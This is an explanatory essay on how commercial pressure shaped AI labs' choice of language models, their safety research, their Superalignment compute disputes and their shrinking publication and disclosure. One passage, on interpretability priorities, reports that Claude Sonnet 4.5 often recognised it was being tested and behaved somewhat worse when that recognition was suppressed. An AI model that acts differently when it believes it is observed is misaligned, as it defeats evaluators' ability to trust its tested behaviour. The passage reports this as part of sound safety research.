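Google Brain lacked one too, although its researchers had helped invent the transformer and had built a capable chatbot by 2020. *The Infinity Man*, another review of the biography, says the book describes in detail how both Google and DeepMind failed to capitalise on the transformer. The most likely shared cause is Google's business. Google earned most of its money from search, so it had little reason to release a program that sometimes invented facts and might answer people's questions without showing them advertisements.

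Google fell behind again years after the talks had ended. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because the company had not prioritised programming enough. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat.

Hassabis has suggested a more practical reason for the first delay. According to The Next Web, he said the merger with Google Brain gave DeepMind computing at a scale it had previously lacked. The lab had enough to train one very large model, Gopher, in 2020, though perhaps not enough to train such models regularly.

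Google's commercial worries explain DeepMind's later turn to large language models much better than they explain its late start on them. After ChatGPT appeared, Pichai demanded that the lab build its own large language model, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. DeepMind had made its name with games and then with proteins, but PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reported that most of the AlphaFold authors had new assignments by July 2026. That August, Pichai and Hassabis announced a reorganisation that put Gemini's development, the lab's frontier research and the Gemini app under the same executive.

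### How OpenAI came to sell language models

OpenAI's best-known early projects were also about games and robots. Within about four years it had dropped most of them and was selling access to a language model:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | Released Gym, a collection of tasks for testing reinforcement learning |
| June 2018 | Published the first GPT paper |
| March 2019 | Set up the capped-profit company |
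| April 2019 | Beat the *Dota 2* world champions at its program's last live event |
| July 2019 | Received $1 billion from Microsoft |
| October 2019 | Showed a robotic hand solving a Rubik's Cube |
| June 2020 | Offered GPT-3 to businesses as an online service |
| October 2020 | Decided to stop robotics research, which became public in July 2021 |
| August 2021 | Offered its programming model, Codex, to software developers |
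| November 2022 | Released ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Began selling ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 a month |

The timing suggests that money drove OpenAI's move away from robotics. The company gave up robotics four months after it started selling access to GPT-3, and it said at the launch that commercial products were one way to pay for its research. Its robotic hand was not a comparable product. The hand solved a Rubik's Cube in about 60 per cent of attempts, and in only 20 per cent from the hardest starting positions.

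OpenAI began its language research before it had any investors. In April 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues described a network they had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units turned out to track whether a review was favourable, although the training data had no such labels. Radford's first GPT paper followed in June 2018, nine months before OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money.

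OpenAI also had scientific reasons for closing the robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said in 2021 that the field did not have enough data. Robots produce data slowly and break down, whereas the internet already held vast amounts of text. Zaremba still thought the team's approach was sound, and said a company whose mission was robotics should have carried on.

Anthropic's early history weakens the commercial explanation for why labs chose to work on language models. Its founders had patient backers and nothing to sell, and they still chose language models. DeepMind trained Gopher at about the same time, when all its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. The results of scaling were apparently enough reason for a lab to work on language.

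The need for revenue better explains how soon OpenAI turned its models into products. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, partly because it feared speeding up an AI race. It could afford to wait because it had just closed a large funding round. OpenAI had far larger computing bills, and its partner Microsoft wanted to put OpenAI's models into products.

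According to press reports, OpenAI began to rebuild a robotics team in 2024, when it had much more money, as well as language models that could help a robot follow instructions. This suggests that its leaders had put robotics aside because they were short of resources and data rather than because they had lost interest.

### What happened to safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team called Superalignment. The team had four years to find out how people could control very capable AI.

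This promise was vaguer than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing and promised the team 20 over four years. It could supply 5 a year, or 1 or 2 a year at first and most of the rest at the end. If the whole company used 50 units in the first year and doubled that every year, the team's share at a steady 5 units a year would fall from 10 per cent to just over 1 per cent by the fourth year.

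In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The episode is good evidence that safety researchers at OpenAI competed for processors and lost, but weaker evidence that commerce was the only reason. Processors were scarce throughout the company, and Sutskever, the team's most senior supporter, had lost his influence because he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier.

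*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on language models and similar systems published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. It credited each institution according to its share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Safety and reliability accounted for 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

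A rising share of papers on safety is some evidence that commercial pressure did not simply crush safety research, but the share can mislead when a lab also publishes less. If a lab goes from 100 papers a year with 15 on safety to 40 papers with 12 on safety, the share doubles from 15 to 30 per cent, although the lab has published fewer safety papers and may have spent less on the subject. This could easily happen, because safety papers usually reveal less to competitors than papers on training methods do.

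Counts of papers and citations can also understate a lab's research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which found 80 relevant papers from three companies, warned that labs might keep some safety research from competitors or not bother to write it up. Strauss and colleagues' data seem to lack OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total in their data, 17,709, by nearly three-quarters.

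The labs' own language is an even cruder guide, because a company can use a word more often without giving the researchers any more processors. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) searched 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications from 2015 to 2025. Terms for safety and risk dominated both, "alignment" became much more common after 2021, and ethics stayed marginal.

Commercial interests show more clearly in the kinds of safety problem that companies study. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks:

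| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in the study | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

The companies published almost as many papers as the universities on errors, which annoy paying customers, but far fewer on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. The numbers are small and a keyword search misses some papers, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if customers' complaints influence research. None of the papers on persuasion and similar subjects dealt with people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, although lawsuits had already raised both problems.

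Strauss and colleagues also blame the fact that many people at the labs worry most about a future model acting on its own. These people therefore test models before release and pay less attention to how people use them afterwards. Founders with that worry would probably have chosen such research under any legal form. Christiano was already working on alignment at OpenAI in 2017, when it was a nonprofit with no product to sell.

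Pressure for quick results might also change safety research without reducing it. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced new priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. The team had been trying to explain neural networks fully, but would now concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving and already helped Anthropic monitor models in use. The tools were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

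The announcement came two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, but investor pressure is not the only possible explanation. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change about a year earlier and defended it on research grounds. Nanda began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to trust. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal patterns linked to that recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse. The researchers had learned something important about safety while understanding only a small part of the network.

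Two teams with different employers reached much the same conclusion, which suggests that the research persuaded them. They may also both believe that very powerful AI is close, which would give them a reason to prefer quick results whoever owns the lab.

### What the labs stopped publishing

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, it warned that concerns about safety and security would probably reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it that November. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size, data and training, but OpenAI sold access to the model instead of releasing it.

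OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the data and the training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders can't tell which reason counted for more, since either could explain the omissions. But Sutskever had already recommended less openness in an email of January 2016, when the lab had no product to protect, so safety was not just an excuse that OpenAI thought up later.

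In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and that researchers needed several approvals. Three former researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind was most reluctant to publish work that rivals could use, or that made Gemini look worse than other models. Safety can't be the reason for holding back a paper that just makes Gemini look bad, because such a paper doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

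Hodson heard complaints about DeepMind's internal approvals in 2019, well before ChatGPT, so competition can't explain all of the approvals. But secrecy spread after ChatGPT came out. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and sometimes to stop publishing, although the freedom to publish had helped recruit many of them.

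In 2022 DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that both companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They thought the lab might be publishing less on purpose, but also that it had shifted from pure research to building Gemini. Researchers working on a product may have nothing to publish even if nobody forbids it.

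The fall looks larger when compared with the growth of the field. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, or growth of about 26 per cent a year. This rate is slightly overstated because one of the five conferences did not take place in 2014. A lab that published the same number of papers every year would have lost about nine-tenths of its share over the decade, even if it became no more secretive.

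AI start-ups publish very little research. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team looked for papers from 317 AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion while private. They counted only papers whose first or corresponding author worked at the company. More than half the companies had none, and all 317 together produced about one in a thousand AI papers in 2025, according to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. OpenAI had almost 40 per cent of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

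The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where these companies now put much of their research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told the same outlet that the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its results. Another researcher, Nur Ahmed, explained that many companies don't because they gain little by revealing a method, whereas a drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it through patents. Google patented parts of the transformer, and rivals used the design without paying.

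By Ghosh's standard, the leading labs have become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that they no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, amount of data or training time of several of their largest models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that companies' average score in a study of how much they disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies.

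Labs that give their models away have also become less open about their data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data made up 79 per cent of open-model downloads in 2022 but only 39 per cent in 2025. DeepSeek, for instance, has not released the text it trained its open models on. Copyright lawsuits give a lab another reason not to disclose its data, whether or not it has competitors.

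Some labs have also tried to limit what outsiders publish. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought considerable control over what independent evaluators could say about their models (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). This is more serious than a lab keeping its own methods secret, because the public relies on evaluators to check the labs' safety claims.

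Labs still publish some of their work despite competition. DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code, but released the code for academic use six months later after many scientists objected. In August 2025, OpenAI released two language models that anyone could download, its first such release since GPT-2. Competition from DeepSeek, which had given away R1 that January, may have made OpenAI more open.

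On 22 November 2026 OpenAI also published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict text they have not seen. Only OpenAI could have supplied these figures. The evaluation organisation METR used them to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Competitors learned how fast OpenAI was improving but not its methods, and the figures were good publicity for a company that still hoped to sell shares to the public.
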